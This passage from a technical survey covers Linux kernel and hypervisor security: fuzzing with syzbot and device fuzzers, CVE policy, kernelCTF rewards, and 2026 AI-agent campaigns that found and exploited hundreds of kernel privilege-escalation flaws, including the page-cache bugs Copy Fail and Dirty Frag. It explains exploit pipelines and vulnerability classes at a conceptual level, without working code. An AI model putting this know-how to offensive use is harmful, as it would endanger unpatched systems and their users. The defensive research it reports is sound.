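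SyzScope found high-risk consequences for 183 of the 1,170 bugs, or about 16%. Bugs that syzbot had reported as reads of freed or out-of-bounds memory were much more likely to be high-risk (137 of 287) than those it had reported as warnings, failed internal checks or bad pointers (46 of 883).

These labels affect how quickly developers act. Zou and colleagues found that developers took an average of 29 days to attempt a fix for out-of-bounds writes and 89 days for out-of-bounds reads. One out-of-bounds read in the kernel's network code went almost four months without an attempted fix and never received a CVE. Using SyzScope, the team showed that an attacker could exploit this bug to take over the kernel's flow of execution, and they wrote a working demonstration.

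They did this for only three of the 183 bugs. A complete exploit must also arrange the kernel's memory correctly and get past several protections, so a high-risk bug is not necessarily exploitable. The team checked 83 bugs by hand and found that SyzScope had missed some of the consequences of nine, partly because those consequences depended on timing, but it had already rated all nine as high-risk. Its definition of risk covers only what happens to memory, not the rights an attacker needs to trigger the bug.

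In *Re: Policy regarding linux-next only changes*, Theodore Tso (2026), who works on Linux file systems, told the kernel's mailing list that the vast majority of the syzbot bugs he sees require administrator rights or a deliberately corrupted disk image. Someone who already has full control of the machine gains nothing by exploiting these bugs. Tso would accept patches for them, but neither he nor the people who pay for the work consider them a priority.

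This argument is strong for file systems but weaker elsewhere. Linux can let an ordinary user create a user namespace, a compartment in which that user has administrator rights over, for example, a private network. The user can then reach much of the machine's kernel networking code without administrator rights over the rest of it. *ExploitGym* therefore treats permission to create user namespaces as extra attack surface, which its operators can switch on or off.

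Tetsuo Handa (2026), who writes many fixes for syzbot bugs, replied to Tso that a minor bug in one part of the kernel can keep syzbot from finding a critical one in another. If a test machine keeps crashing on the same trivial error, it never reaches the code that would run after the error. Leaving harmless bugs unfixed therefore makes it harder to know whether dangerous ones remain.

### Flaws with working exploits

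An exploit that crosses the boundary is the clearest evidence that a flaw threatens it. Google pays for such exploits through kernelCTF, where researchers attack Linux kernels that Google has set up as targets. According to *ExploitGym*, each published entry contains the exploit, a description of the flaw and references to the patch.

In its most recent count, from June 2023, Google (2023) reviewed 42 submissions and put total rewards at $1.8 million. In the preceding year, 60% of submissions had exploited io_uring, even though developers fix bugs in that interface in a median of six days. Google responded by limiting the use of io_uring in its own products, which suggests that quick fixes had not made it safe enough to leave exposed.

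Two people can submit exploits for the same flaw, so submissions can outnumber distinct flaws. Li and colleagues tested SyzHarness on 100 flaws from kernelCTF, so the number of distinct flaws had presumably reached at least 100 by 2026. That is a small fraction of the bugs on syzbot's dashboard, but it is only a minimum for how many are exploitable. The count depends on how many skilled people take part and on what Google is willing to pay for. For one target, Google disables io_uring and, in newer kernels, part of the packet filter, and accepts only the first submission for each kernel version. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that AI agents have since produced working exploits for 948 kernel flaws in a single scan by OpenAI.

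In *CVE-2023-52927*, Hoàng Hải Long describes finding an old syzbot report of a use of freed memory in the kernel's packet filter. Nobody had fixed the bug, and he wrote a successful kernelCTF exploit for it. Anyone else could have read the same report, because the dashboard is public. Bai and colleagues' sample of fixed bugs would have excluded this one while it remained open.

Researchers at Seoul National University won $92,337 for another entry, "Bad Epoll". It gives an ordinary user full control and may affect the latest Android devices (gHale, 2026, *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*). The size of the reward suggests that such exploits were still valuable in 2026, despite nine years of continuous fuzzing.

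### What a kernel CVE means

Most syzbot bugs had no CVE when Zou and colleagues did their work, so CVEs could not reliably separate the dangerous bugs from the rest. The team requested CVEs for 32 of the high-risk bugs and had received eight when they wrote their paper. One of the eight led Ubuntu, Fedora, Red Hat and Debian to act immediately, although the fix was already available.

The kernel's developers took over assigning its CVE numbers in February 2024. Linux Kernel Monkey Log's *Linux CVE assignment process* explains that the kernel's security team does not mark or announce security fixes, so a separate CVE team has to find them among all the changes that go into stable kernels. Jones (2024), in *How kernel CVE numbers are assigned*, describes how he and two colleagues each read and voted on every change in their first full release. A change with three votes got a CVE, and a change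 with two got a second review and a discussion.

The kernel's CVE team deliberately assigns CVEs to a broad range of bugs. The Linux kernel project's *CVEs* argues that "almost any bug might be exploitable to compromise the security of the kernel", and that this is often not evident when developers fix the bug. The team also cannot know how people use Linux, and a flaw that no attacker can reach on one machine may be easy to exploit on another. Jones adds that a minor flaw can serve as one step in a longer attack. The team therefore does not rate severity. It assigns a CVE only after a fix exists, and leaves users to decide whether the flaw affects them.

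Most kernel changes do not get a CVE. By June 2024 the team had issued 863 CVEs for 16,514 changes, about 5%, and had withdrawn 65 after objections. Jones would never consider a fix for a broken LED driver for a CVE, but he does consider any crash or hang. Even so, Marcus Meissner (2026) of the Linux distributor SUSE put the total number of kernel CVEs for 2024 and 2025 at around 4,500 or more, and said that his company had had to automate much of its work to cope.

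The complaints intensified in July 2026, when the team published 432 CVEs in about 31 hours. In *432 Linux kernel CVEs*, posted to a security mailing list, Schaumann (2026) argued that no one could realistically rank so many individual changes. In the same discussion, Sultan Alsawaf (2026), a kernel developer at the Linux distributor CIQ, complained that the CVEs contained too little information about real-world impact and that their severity scores were a poor guide to which ones mattered.

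Alsawaf then had language models sort all 481 kernel CVEs published since the start of the month. Each CVE went through progressively more expensive checks until one of them dismissed it:

| Check | CVEs examined | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the CVE's basic details | 481 | 214 |
| Reading the code of the fix | 267 | 204 |
| Studying the kernel's source code to see whether an attacker could exploit the flaw | 63 | 36 |
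| Trying to refute each remaining finding, then ranking | 27 | 18 |

The report describes the nine remaining CVEs as serious for particular systems, but none as an emergency for Linux users in general. One affects servers that use SEV-SNP, an AMD processor feature that protects virtual machines, and could let a malicious guest take over the host. Another could let an attacker on the local network run code in the kernel, but only on machines with a certain old network card in an unusual mode. The exercise cost about $192, or 40 cents per CVE.

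Cybersecurity Help's *SB20260513116* (2026), a commercial bulletin on a Debian kernel update of May 2026, gave similar proportions. Of the 399 flaws it covered, it rated 1% as high severity, 14% as medium and 85% as low. The agreement is only rough evidence, because the two sources used different methods and neither tested its ratings by writing exploits.

Alsawaf's own list also reveals weaknesses in the triage. The models judged one flaw in the KVM hypervisor to be a real use of freed memory on the host with potential for escalation, but dismissed it because it was "already fixed upstream". Under the kernel team's policy, nearly every CVE is already fixed by the time it is published, but systems without the fix are still vulnerable. Later checks overturned two earlier ratings and corrected the reasoning behind a third, so a single pass would have been unreliable. Yet 214 CVEs got little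 more than a single pass, and nobody has published a check of how many of them were wrongly dismissed.

Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), another member of the CVE team, rejected the idea that the July batch signaled a sudden danger. He had fallen behind during six weeks of conferences and vacations, then caught up over a weekend. He advised users to install every update, as Android does for billions of devices. Users who insist on choosing among them can automatically compare the files a CVE concerns with the files their own kernel includes. He said this leaves about 10% of CVEs to consider on a normal system.

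The evidence supports the kernel team's view that severity is hard to judge from a bug report. Nearly half of the apparently harmless reads that SyzScope examined were high-risk, and all nine of Alsawaf's serious flaws depended on how a machine was set up. This difficulty also makes the number of kernel CVEs useless as a measure of danger. The number can rise without any change in the kernel's code, as it does when the team clears a backlog and did when the policy changed in 2024. The same caution applies to 2026, when, according to TechSpot (2026), CVEs fixed per kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI systems found more bugs.

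Known attacks are a much narrower measure. *Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2025* (LinuxSecurity, 2025) reports that the US government added seven Linux kernel flaws that year to its catalogue of flaws attackers have used. The catalogue misses attacks that nobody noticed, so the true number is higher by an unknown amount. One of the seven, an out-of-bounds write in the packet filter that gives an ordinary user full control, had a CVE number from 2021. For a flaw that old, the most important delay is probably between the release of a fix and its installation, which syzbot does not measure.

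## What AI agents found in the Linux kernel in 2026

In 2026, AI agents found serious flaws in the Linux kernel that remained after ten years of fuzzing. An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a compiler or a virtual machine, and act on the results. While syzkaller generates programs until one crashes the kernel, an agent mostly reads the source code, works out how it could go wrong and then tries to prove it. In one run in October, OpenAI's agents found 948 flaws that let an ordinary user take full control of a Linux machine.

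Earlier searches of this kind needed little tooling. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* describes how Heelan found a flaw in the kernel's file-sharing server with OpenAI's o3 model and no tools. In 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the company's coding agent, Claude Code, in a simple loop over every source file in the kernel. According to InfoQ's *Copy Fail and Dirty Frag*, he found five flaws this way, including a buffer overflow that an attacker could exploit over a network. The overflow had been in the kernel for 23 years. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini said in a talk quoted in *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. KASAN is designed to catch buffer overflows, so fuzzers had presumably never triggered this one.

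Agents also wrote exploits. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, the model behind its Project Glasswing, had gained full control of Linux without human help by exploiting subtle race conditions.

### OpenAI's run of October 2026

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, describes a pipeline in which different agents look for flaws, confirm them, judge whether an attacker could exploit them and draft patches.

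The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, so "scout" agents first picked files that mattered for security and that a user with few privileges could reach. Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026) puts the selection at 5,034 targets with about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel. This stage cost $3,426. "Analyst" agents then read the selected code and flagged suspicious logic.

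In the remaining stages, triage agents started isolated virtual machines and tried to trigger each suspected flaw, according to Leong's *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux* (2026). Exploit agents tried to turn the confirmed flaws into full control of the machine, which required getting past defenses such as KASLR, which loads the kernel at a random address, and SMEP, which stops the kernel from executing code in an ordinary process's memory. The test machines ran a standard Linux distribution with its protections switched on, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

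| Stage | Flaws | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected after reading the code | 2,308 | |
| Reproduced in a virtual machine | 1,724 | 75% |
| Turned into a working privilege escalation | 948 | 55% |

The last row counts distinct flaws. The agents wrote 1,169 working exploits, but some were variants that relied on the same flaw. They also produced 291 demonstrations of information leaks.

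These proportions are far higher than in syzbot's record, where most bugs seem to need administrator rights or a corrupted disk image. This is probably mainly because the scouts concentrated on code that an ordinary user can reach and the analysts looked for security flaws. The 55% therefore does not apply to kernel bugs in general, and extrapolating from the 948 to the unread 93% of the code would greatly overstate how many such flaws the kernel contains.

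The run cost about $1.2 million in model usage fees, or roughly $1,280 per exploitable flaw, including the fees for unsuccessful candidates and for drafting patches. Google's kernelCTF program paid about 70 times that per-flaw cost for the "Bad Epoll" exploit, although the reward doesn't measure what the exploit cost to develop, and Google's targets may be harder.

OpenAI had done a similar run in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 flaws for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the October run used the same research harness, so the improvement came from a better model, GPT-6 Cyber, and from spending more than twice as much. The October run exploited 5.7 times as many flaws, even though developers had spent three more months fixing the kernel. July's 166 was therefore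 far below the total, and October's 948 is also only a minimum.

Some of the flaws were already public. By the end of the ten days of running and analysis, developers had merged fixes for 61 of the 948 and were preparing patches for another 43. People were openly discussing a further 299. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes this last group as "a third of the flaws". Radar Digital notes that these counts partly reflect independent work by Linux developers.

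| Status after ten days | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fix merged | 61 | 6% |
| Patch in preparation | 43 | 5% |
| Under public discussion | 299 | 32% |
| None of these | 545 | 57% |

syzbot publishes its findings, so it had presumably reported few of the 545 flaws in the last row, at least in a form that anyone recognized as dangerous. A harmless-looking crash on its dashboard could still come from one of them, as SyzScope's results suggest. Even so, several hundred exploitable flaws seem to have survived a decade of fuzzing in 7% of the kernel's code.

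These findings all concern the boundary between an ordinary user and the kernel. Many of the 948 flaws may also threaten containers, but a strict system-call filter would stop attackers from reaching some of them. An exploit that gives full control on a standard distribution would need changes to work from inside a browser's sandbox, and might not work there even then.

Radar Digital also reports that OpenAI found at least ten techniques in a sample of 166 exploits that were new even to the outside experts it consulted. OpenAI has not published the details. Kernel defenses such as KASLR are meant to make unfixed flaws hard to exploit, and their designers work from the techniques they know about. New techniques therefore weaken the case for relying on those defenses.

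### Flaws in the page cache

Three flaws from the spring of 2026, Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia, illustrate a kind of error that fuzzing may never detect. All three let attackers abuse the page cache, the area of memory where the kernel keeps the contents of recently used files so that it does not have to read them from disk each time. All processes share these cached copies, so a process with permission only to read a file must not be able to change its copy in the cache. Copy Fail and Dirty Frag let an ordinary user write small amounts of data into the cached copies of files that belonged to others. Some of these files are programs that run with administrator rights, so changing them was enough to take over the machine.

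The security company Theori disclosed Copy Fail on April 29. The flaw dated from 2017, when developers changed part of the kernel's cryptography code to write its output over its input instead of into separate memory. In some cases the memory being overwritten belonged to the page cache. Theori found the flaw with its AI tool, Xint Code, after a single prompt from an operator and about an hour of scanning the cryptography code.

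Researcher Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag eight days later and described it as an extension of the same class. It combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code, one from 2017 and the other from 2023. Each is blocked by default on some systems, but InfoQ reports that together they gave full control of every major distribution Kim tested.

Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AI eyes scanning for bugs create a worrisome Linux security trend*, treats Copy Fail, Dirty Frag and Fragnesia as evidence of what AI tools can find with a prompt or two. Copy Fail is the strongest evidence for this. AI's part in Dirty Frag may have been indirect, since Theori had already drawn attention to this class of flaw. Igor Seletskiy, who runs the Linux company CloudLinux, told Vaughan-Nichols that there are normally one or two privilege escalations a year that affect several distributions. In 2026, three became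 public in less than four weeks.

These flaws had gone unnoticed because sanitizers detect accesses to memory that the kernel should not touch at all, and here the kernel wrote to valid memory that was in use. KASAN does not track which file a piece of memory holds or who may change it. Dirty Frag also did not depend on a race. Kim called it a deterministic logic bug and noted that a failed attempt does not crash the kernel. A fuzzer could therefore have triggered the forbidden write many times and recorded each run as normal.

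An oracle for this class could check after each test that files the program had no right to change still had the same contents. But the kernel depends on many such rules. Bai and colleagues say the deepest difference between repairing kernels and repairing ordinary programs is that conventions about object ownership and lock order appear in no test suite.

Human reviewers missed the flaws too. InfoQ suggests that people who review cryptographic code mainly check whether the cryptography is correct and seldom ask where memory came from. Reviewers had a warning in 2022, when a flaw called Dirty Pipe let ordinary users write to the page cache through a different part of the kernel. Copy Fail and the older half of Dirty Frag were five years old by then, and they stayed in the kernel for another four.

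Containers gave no protection against Copy Fail, because all containers on a host share its page cache. A write to the cache from one container changes what every other container reads. Casey Ellis of the security company Bugcrowd considered these systems especially exposed: clusters that run several customers' containers on one kernel, servers that automatically test code submitted by strangers, and container sandboxes in which AI agents run commands.

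### Agents and fuzzers compared

Bug reports from an AI agent that has only read the code may be mistaken, because they lack the evidence of a fault that a fuzzer's crash provides. Google's Sashiko, an AI system that reviews proposed kernel patches, sends developers reports of this kind as text. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Wu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 48 Sashiko review threads in which 16 of the reviews were incorrect.

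ReproCue is a system for turning AI reviews into programs that trigger the reported bug. It first tried to reproduce 806 old kernel bugs and succeeded with 317. From the successful attempts it derived a procedure for each part of the kernel, including the usual order of steps, the errors that occur at each step and the earlier step to return to after each error. For a new review, one agent follows the relevant procedure to write the program while another builds a suitable kernel and virtual machine.

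Wu and colleagues tested ReproCue on 100 recent Sashiko reviews. They compared it with their own version of K-Repro, an earlier agent, and with SyzDirect, a fuzzer that steers its search towards a chosen place in the code. A crash counted as a match only if it was the failure the review described.

| Result on 100 reviews | ReproCue | K-Repro | SyzDirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed the kernel | 52 | 13 | 27 |
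| Crash matched the review | 49 | 10 | 9 |
| Average time per review | 73 minutes | 2 hours | 24 hours |
| Average model charges per review | $0.21 | $0.31 | none |

Including failures, ReproCue took about two and a half hours and cost about 43 cents for each matching crash. SyzDirect took about 267 hours. The fuzzer crashed the kernel fairly often, but two-thirds of its crashes were unrelated to the review, and a person would have had to sort them out.

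One reason for the gap is that syzkaller's description language cannot express some inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a flaw that can be triggered only by a BPF program that calls a certain kernel function. The program has to identify the function by a number that the kernel assigns at runtime. syzkaller's description approximates this number as an integer from 1 to 5, but the real one is far larger. An agent can look up the number and write a program that uses it. ReproCue succeeded on six of the 13 reviews that concerned BPF, and SyzDirect succeeded on none.

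The test environment matters just as much. Of the 100 reviews, 61 needed a non-default setup, such as a different type of processor, several processor cores or extra software for Bluetooth. A fuzzer normally tests the kernel and machine its operators have configured, but ReproCue changes that setup when a test shows that something is missing. It reproduced five of the ten driver bugs, while the other two systems reproduced none.

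Failure to reproduce a bug does not show that the report was false. ReproCue tried to reproduce 100 bugs already known to be real, half from syzbot and half from CVEs, and succeeded on 64. If it does equally well on real bugs that Sashiko reports, its 49 successes imply that about 77 of the 100 reviews were correct. This crude estimate is not far from the two-thirds found in the evaluation of 48 threads. Similarly, the agents in OpenAI's run could not reproduce 584 of their 2,308 suspected flaws. Some of these were surely false alarms, but others may be real flaws that are hard to trigger.

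False reports add to the cost of finding flaws because people have to check them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, which describes a program for repairing open-source software, acknowledges that the company's models produce many false positives, so engineers from the security company Trail of Bits review every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it. OpenAI's researchers did the same for the kernel run, according to an Axios report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). The $1,280 per flaw covers only model charges, so the full cost was higher.

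Agents also miss flaws close to ones they find. According to Notebookcheck, a single change in 2023 introduced two race conditions into the same 2,500 lines of kernel code. Anthropic's Mythos found one but missed the other, Bad Epoll. Bad Epoll's two conflicting operations collide only within a window of about six machine instructions. Its finder wrote an exploit that succeeds about 99% of the time on the systems tested, and reports that the flaw can be triggered from inside Chrome's sandbox.

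Fuzzers and agents are therefore both still needed. Fuzzers run cheaply around the clock and find failures that nobody had reason to suspect. Agents can check code against rules that no sanitizer checks and set up conditions that no fuzzer's interface description covers, but they still have to notice that something looks wrong.

### More reports than maintainers can handle

The number of CVEs per kernel release rose suddenly after version 6.19. A graph by Greg Kroah-Hartman, described by TechSpot, shows an average of about 500 for versions 6.9 to 6.19. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports roughly 1,200 for version 7.0 and nearly 2,000 for 7.2, and attributes the increase to better searching, not a worse kernel. The count is a poor measure of danger but a better measure of the work involved, because somebody had to write, review and merge a fix for each CVE.

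Kernel maintainers told Carlini that AI bug reports had gone from noise to legitimate findings, and that the kernel's security lists were receiving between five and ten valid ones a day, a rate of roughly 1,800 to 3,700 a year. Wu and colleagues note that more than half of all proposed kernel patches had received no response over the previous year.

Wu's team tested whether reports get more attention when they come with a reproducer. They sent their 49 successful reproducers to the relevant mailing-list threads and compared the responses with those that a month of emails from Sashiko and syzbot had received.

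| Reports from | Received a reply | Confirmed as a bug | Confirmed, as a share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sashiko (text only) | 21.2% | 9.3% | 44% |
| syzbot | 19.5% | 16.4% | 84% |
| ReproCue | 71.4% | 69.4% | 97% |

The last column suggests that maintainers who reply are far more likely to accept a report backed by a crash. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of a reproducer, because Wu and colleagues sent only reports they had already verified, whereas Sashiko's emails include its mistakes. Many syzbot reports also come with reproducers, yet syzbot's reply rate is low. ReproCue's emails went to people who were already discussing the patch, while a syzbot report may concern old code that nobody is working on. Timing and audience probably account for much of the difference between ReproCue and syzbot.

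Reproducers still settled some disputes. In one thread, developers took about 50 hours to acknowledge a bug after the AI's written warning. ReproCue later produced a working test for the same bug in about an hour. In another case, maintainers had already merged a patch that caused a use of freed memory by the time ReproCue demonstrated the problem.

### Repairs against attacks

Finding flaws in bulk helps defenders a great deal, because a merged fix removes a flaw for every attacker, including those who had kept it secret. Agents can also draft the patch, the step that causes most of the delay in fixing bugs that syzbot finds. OpenAI sent maintainers hundreds of reports and proposed patches, starting with the most serious. It also limited GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers at first, which gave defenders some time before others could use the model.

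How much time is uncertain, because similar abilities are available elsewhere. TechSpot reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, helped uncover more than 1,000 critical flaws in major open-source projects, including the kernel. ReproCue got its best results with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap model from another Chinese company. Defenders also have to deal with every flaw, because an attacker needs only one that works on the target. After OpenAI's run, 887 of the 948 flaws still had no merged fix. Models can draft patches quickly, but the patches still need review because they can prevent a crash without fixing the bug.

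Publishing a fix for Linux also creates a risk, because anyone can read it as soon as maintainers merge it and work backwards to the flaw. LinuxSecurity reports that researchers tested K-Repro on 100 exploitable kernel flaws, starting from the public patches, and that agents can now do parts of this work that used to require experienced researchers. In Wu and colleagues' tests, ReproCue reproduced 30 of 50 flaws with CVEs, given only the kernel's source code and a description of the bug. Triggering a flaw is only the first step in an exploit, but OpenAI's agents completed the remaining steps for more than half of the flaws they reproduced.

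With Copy Fail, this gap lasted about four weeks even though everyone cooperated. Theori reported the flaw privately on March 23, and maintainers merged a fix into the main version of Linux nine days later. The public announcement came on April 29, and major distributions began shipping the fix over the next few days. Until then, anyone who understood the significance of the public code change could have attacked systems whose owners had no update to install.

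Kim had agreed to keep the Dirty Frag flaws secret while developers prepared fixes, but the secrecy broke down, and he published them on May 7, before any patch existed. The AlmaLinux distribution offered test kernels with a fix the same day and regular updates the next. A distributor that treats a flaw as an emergency can therefore get an update to users within about a day. Distributors probably could not do this for hundreds of flaws at once, and users must still install each update and restart their machines.

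Owners who cannot update immediately can switch off the affected part of the kernel, if they know which part it is and do not need it. But disabling the module responsible for Copy Fail did not stop Dirty Frag, which reached the page cache by another route. As a more general precaution, Ellis recommended no longer sharing a kernel with untrusted code, and instead running that code in a microVM (a virtual machine with very few virtual devices) or on a substitute kernel that itself runs as an ordinary program.

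## Fuzzing the virtual devices of hypervisors

An attacker who exploits a flaw in a guest's kernel gains control of the guest but not of the host. To reach the host, the attacker needs a flaw in the hypervisor, and much of the hypervisor code that a guest can reach belongs to virtual devices. Version 4.0 of QEMU, the open-source program that supplies the devices for many Linux virtual machines, contained more than 400,000 lines of device code. Virtual devices are the most common site of security bugs in hypervisors, according to *Fuzzing Device Emulation in QEMU*, a project page on a fuzzer built for QEMU. *Morphuzz* (Bulekov, Das and colleagues, 2022) attributes the vast majority of reported escape vulnerabilities to them.

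### How a guest talks to a device

A guest controls a device through registers, small storage locations with fixed meanings such as "start" or "address of the next packet". On x86 processors, it can reach them through port I/O or memory-mapped I/O. Port I/O uses special instructions that move one to four bytes at a time to or from 65,536 numbered ports, which are separate from memory. The processor suspends the guest at such an instruction, and the hypervisor passes the port number and value to the code for that device. With memory-mapped I/O, the registers appear at ordinary memory addresses. The hypervisor makes those addresses inaccessible, so any access causes a fault, and the hypervisor then looks up which device the address belongs to.

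Registers are too slow for bulk data, so many devices also use direct memory access (DMA). The guest prepares the data in its own memory and writes only the data's address to a register. The device then reads the data from memory itself. The data is often a chain of descriptors, which are short records that each hold a type, a length and the address of a buffer or of another descriptor. *V-SHUTTLE* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) found that 72.5% of the devices in the five most popular categories of QEMU device used DMA. Bulekov and colleagues point out that all four PCI devices in a standard virtual machine on Google's cloud also use it.

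DMA also allows two unusual kinds of bug. In a double fetch, the device reads a length from guest memory, checks it and then reads it again, and the guest can change it between the two reads. In a reentrancy bug, the guest gives the device an address that belongs to the device's own registers. When the device writes its result there, it starts a new operation before it has finished the old one. Bulekov and colleagues found one in QEMU's USB controller, where the inner operation freed memory that the outer one was still using.

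Researchers usually assume that the attacker controls the guest's kernel. Such an attacker can write any value to any register in any order, and can restart the guest to reach code that runs only while a device starts up.

### The odds against a valid chain

Suppose a device reads a chain of four descriptors. Each begins with a type byte that must have one particular nonzero value, and the first three also contain a 32-bit pointer to the next. The guest has 4 GB of memory, so every 32-bit number is a possible address.

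A simple fuzzer fills one 4 KB page with new random bytes for each try, leaves the rest of memory empty and gives the device a correct pointer to the page. All four type bytes are correct once in 256⁴, or 2³², tries. Each of the three remaining pointers must point into that same page, one of about a million (2²⁰) in memory, so all three do once in 2⁶⁰ tries. The chance of a valid chain is therefore 1 in 2⁹², or about 1 in 5 × 10²⁷.

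Filling all 4 GB with random bytes means that every pointer leads to some data, but the odds that all four type bytes are correct by chance are still 1 in 4.3 billion. A coverage-guided fuzzer could find the correct bytes one at a time, in about 4 × 256 = 1,024 tries, if it could keep each correct descriptor and change only the next one. It can't do that while the data comes from a random pool outside its saved inputs.

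Real chains can be harder to construct. Triggering the flaw in the USB controller required four valid DMA addresses, three of which the device read from earlier structures, and the controller's specification is 645 pages long.

### VDF and HYPER-CUBE

AFL gives a program one block of bytes, but a virtual device takes a long series of reads and writes and does nothing useful until a guest has set it up. Henderson, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *VDF*, therefore recorded a device in real use. They booted Linux, used the device to play a test sound or contact another computer, for example, and logged every access to its registers. For each test, their fuzzer VDF started a new QEMU process, replayed the setup unchanged and then replayed a mutated version of the rest. It measured coverage only in the device's code, so AFL didn't save inputs that only explored other parts of QEMU.

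VDF ran 2.28 billion tests on 18 devices and recorded 348 crashes and 666 hangs, all in six of the devices. These totals count failing inputs, not distinct bugs. VDF's two serious limitations were that it did not fuzz the data that devices read through DMA and that it spent much of its time restarting QEMU.

*Hyper-Cube* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2020) removed both obstacles by giving up coverage guidance. The fuzzer, HYPER-CUBE, is a tiny operating system that boots as a guest. It first looks for every device it can reach, partly by trying all 65,536 ports. Then it generates random bytes and interprets them as operations on any of the interfaces, including making hypercalls and passing pointers to pages of random data for DMA. Every string of bytes is a valid program. If the bytes specify region 17 and the machine has only five, the interpreter divides 17 by five and uses the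 remainder.

HYPER-CUBE runs without a reset until something breaks, often after millions of operations. The same random seed always produces the same stream of operations, so a separate tool can regenerate the stream and reduce it to the few dozen operations needed to reproduce the failure. After a crash, HYPER-CUBE's tiny operating system restarts in 0.22 seconds, compared with 2.3 seconds for a minimal Linux.

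HYPER-CUBE needs only a hypervisor that can boot it, so Schumilo and colleagues could also test products without public source code. They found 54 new bugs in six hypervisors: QEMU/KVM, VirtualBox, VMware Fusion, Parallels Desktop, ACRN and FreeBSD's bhyve.

Schumilo and colleagues also compared HYPER-CUBE with VDF on the version of QEMU that VDF had tested. HYPER-CUBE crashed 8 of 14 devices, while VDF had crashed 3. HYPER-CUBE ran for ten minutes per device on one processor core, while VDF had used six cores for nearly 60 days on most devices. They could not obtain VDF and used its published results instead, but the gap is far too large for differences in equipment to explain. They suggest that VDF lost most of its time to resets, which it needed after every few hundred operations, and that it missed code reachable only through DMA. Coverage guidance still helped VDF with QEMU's SD card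 controller, whose code has many nested conditions. VDF covered 90.5% of the controller's branches and HYPER-CUBE covered 77%.

### Snapshots and nested virtualization

Coverage guidance works only if each test starts from the same state. Otherwise, an input may seem to reach new code because of something an earlier input did. *Nyx* (Schumilo, Aschermann and colleagues, 2021), the same group's next fuzzer, made resets fast enough to combine coverage guidance with HYPER-CUBE's broad reach. It ran the hypervisor under test inside a virtual machine (nested virtualization), with a modified version of HYPER-CUBE's tiny system as the inner hypervisor's guest. When the inner hypervisor crashed, the outer one restored it. A tracing feature of Intel processors recorded which code the inner hypervisor executed, so Nyx did not need its source code either.

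Nyx takes a snapshot of the outer virtual machine, including its memory, processor, devices and disk. During a test, it lists the memory pages that change, then restores only those pages afterwards. It can restore the snapshot thousands of times a second. On a small test program, it ran about 60% as many tests as AFL, which only copies a single process for each test.

In initial 24-hour tests of 16 devices, Nyx and HYPER-CUBE reached nearly the same coverage on ten. Nyx did better on four complex devices and HYPER-CUBE on two. The biggest difference was on the E1000 network card, where HYPER-CUBE covered 66% of the branches and Nyx 55%. Schumilo and colleagues suspect that Nyx's short test cases ended before the card's timers went off.

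Nyx did much better on the USB controller when people described the structures that the controller reads from memory, much as syzkaller's developers describe system calls. The description helped only in combination with coverage guidance, because Nyx still had to find the right values for many numbers in it. The most complex description took about two days to write, and most of that time was spent understanding the device. Nyx found 44 new bugs in QEMU and bhyve, both of which HYPER-CUBE had already tested.

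### Supplying memory on demand

Writing descriptions by hand for every device takes too long, and the descriptions can hide bugs because a device's code does not always follow its specification. V-Shuttle and MORPHUZZ avoid the need for them by exploiting how hypervisors handle DMA. A device's code can't follow a guest's pointer directly, because the guest's memory has different addresses on the host. It has to call a central hypervisor function that translates the address and copies the data. A fuzzer that intercepts this function can detect when a device is about to read memory, at what address and how many bytes, and then supply those bytes. In the invented example, the values of the three pointers no longer matter, because the fuzzer supplies valid data wherever they point.

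V-Shuttle, a fuzzer by Pan and colleagues, passes the device the next bytes of the test input instead of the contents of guest memory. The same bytes may then serve as one kind of descriptor in one run and a different kind in the next, so a saved input can lose its value. V-Shuttle therefore analyzes the device's source code to label each read with the kind of structure it expects, and keeps a separate collection of saved inputs for each kind. It found 35 new flaws in QEMU and VirtualBox, 17 of which received CVEs. Pan and colleagues also adapted it to a commercial platform of the Chinese company Ant Group.

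MORPHUZZ writes its data into guest memory just before the device reads it. It also follows the hypervisor's list of active registers, so that every register access reaches a device. If an input switches on a device, later operations in that input can use the device's registers immediately. After a crash, MORPHUZZ rearranges the log so that the memory contents are in place before the device starts reading. Developers can then replay the log on an ordinary copy of QEMU. Rearranging the log does not work for double fetches, which depend on the memory changing between two reads.

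Bulekov and colleagues measured how much this treatment of DMA contributes by running three versions of their fuzzer on 33 devices for 24 hours each:

| Treatment of DMA | Average branch coverage |
|---|---|
| None | 67.5% |
| Pointers into 3 GB of random data | 69.4% |
| Data supplied on demand | 81.1% |

Because everything else stayed the same, this is better evidence than a comparison between fuzzers from different teams. As in the invented example, filling memory with random data does little when the fuzzer cannot control what the device reads there. The gains were largest for devices that depend heavily on DMA. Coverage of one storage controller rose from 35% with random data to 88%, while coverage of the parallel port, which does not use DMA data, stayed at 39%.

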